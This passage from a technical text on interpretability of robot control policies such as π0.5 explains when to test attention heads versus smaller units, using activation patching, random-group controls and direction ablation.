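Autoencoder features have the most detailed intervention evidence, but the top features differ with the random seed used in training. Jin and colleagues trained autoencoders from different seeds, and any two shared at most two of their top five features. Removing each autoencoder's top features still reduced success in π0.5 by 67 to 89 points. A finding about a particular feature may therefore not carry over to another autoencoder, even one trained on the same policy.

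### When to stop testing heads

Studying units smaller than heads makes sense when a layer clearly carries the difference between two tasks but no group of its heads accounts for it. To test for this, an experimenter can keep the scene fixed, run the policy with each of two instructions, and copy a layer's whole attention output from one run into the other. If the robot switches tasks, that layer carries the difference. The experimenter can then copy only the outputs of selected groups of heads, and compare the effect with that of copying random groups of the same size from that layer.

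If copying a small group of heads switches the task about as often as copying the whole layer, heads are a suitable unit and there is no need to study smaller ones. If the robot switches only when nearly all the heads are copied, the signal is probably spread across them. If copying the whole layer has no effect, the experimenter should try another layer before looking for features in this one. If the results are too noisy to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, the experimenter should run more episodes rather than move to a smaller unit.

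A head that every task needs calls for another test, because it may carry several signals. The experimenter can find the direction $u$, of length one, that best separates the head's outputs on two tasks, and replace only that part of the output with its average $\bar{s}$ over both:

$$z' = z - (z \cdot u)\,u + \bar{s}\,u$$

Suppose the robot now confuses the two tasks but still moves normally, whereas removing the whole head makes it fail at both. The head then carries a task signal alongside something more general, and further tests should target features within it. An equally large change in a random direction is needed as a control, as the experiments on π0.5's action expert show.

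Which unit to study below the level of the head depends on the purpose. Features suit questions about objects and movements, and neurons are an easy place to start in models that output actions as tokens. Weight masks are useful for retraining one task without disturbing the others, though for now they are practical mainly in small policies.
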